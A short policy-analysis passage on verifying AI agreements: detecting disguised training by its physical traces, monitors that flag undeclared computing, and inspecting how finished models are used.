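Training still has to update the model, and the update leaves a physical trace. By looking specifically for this trace, Gargiulo and Kulp raised the detection rate for their hardest disguise from 48–88% to at least 98%. This is good evidence against the claim that disguised training is already undetectable, though it does not show that the trace will survive new training methods or a determined effort to hide it.

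Kimpson's approach does not depend on telling training apart from other work. His monitor cannot distinguish training from scientific computing, but it raised an alarm at both when the operator had declared neither. He compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions rather than a finding of guilt. But the operator would have to declare every kind of work, and inspectors would have to record each one. This may be manageable for a data centre that runs a few models, but much harder for a cloud company whose customers can run almost anything.

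An agreement could also limit how developers use finished models. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to verify rules on both training and large-scale use, so inspectors would account for all the computing and test the models and data those rules covered. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's files inside a secure, closely monitored data centre so that inspectors would know about every copy in use. Either approach would bring ordinary commercial services under inspection, including the questions that millions of customers ask.
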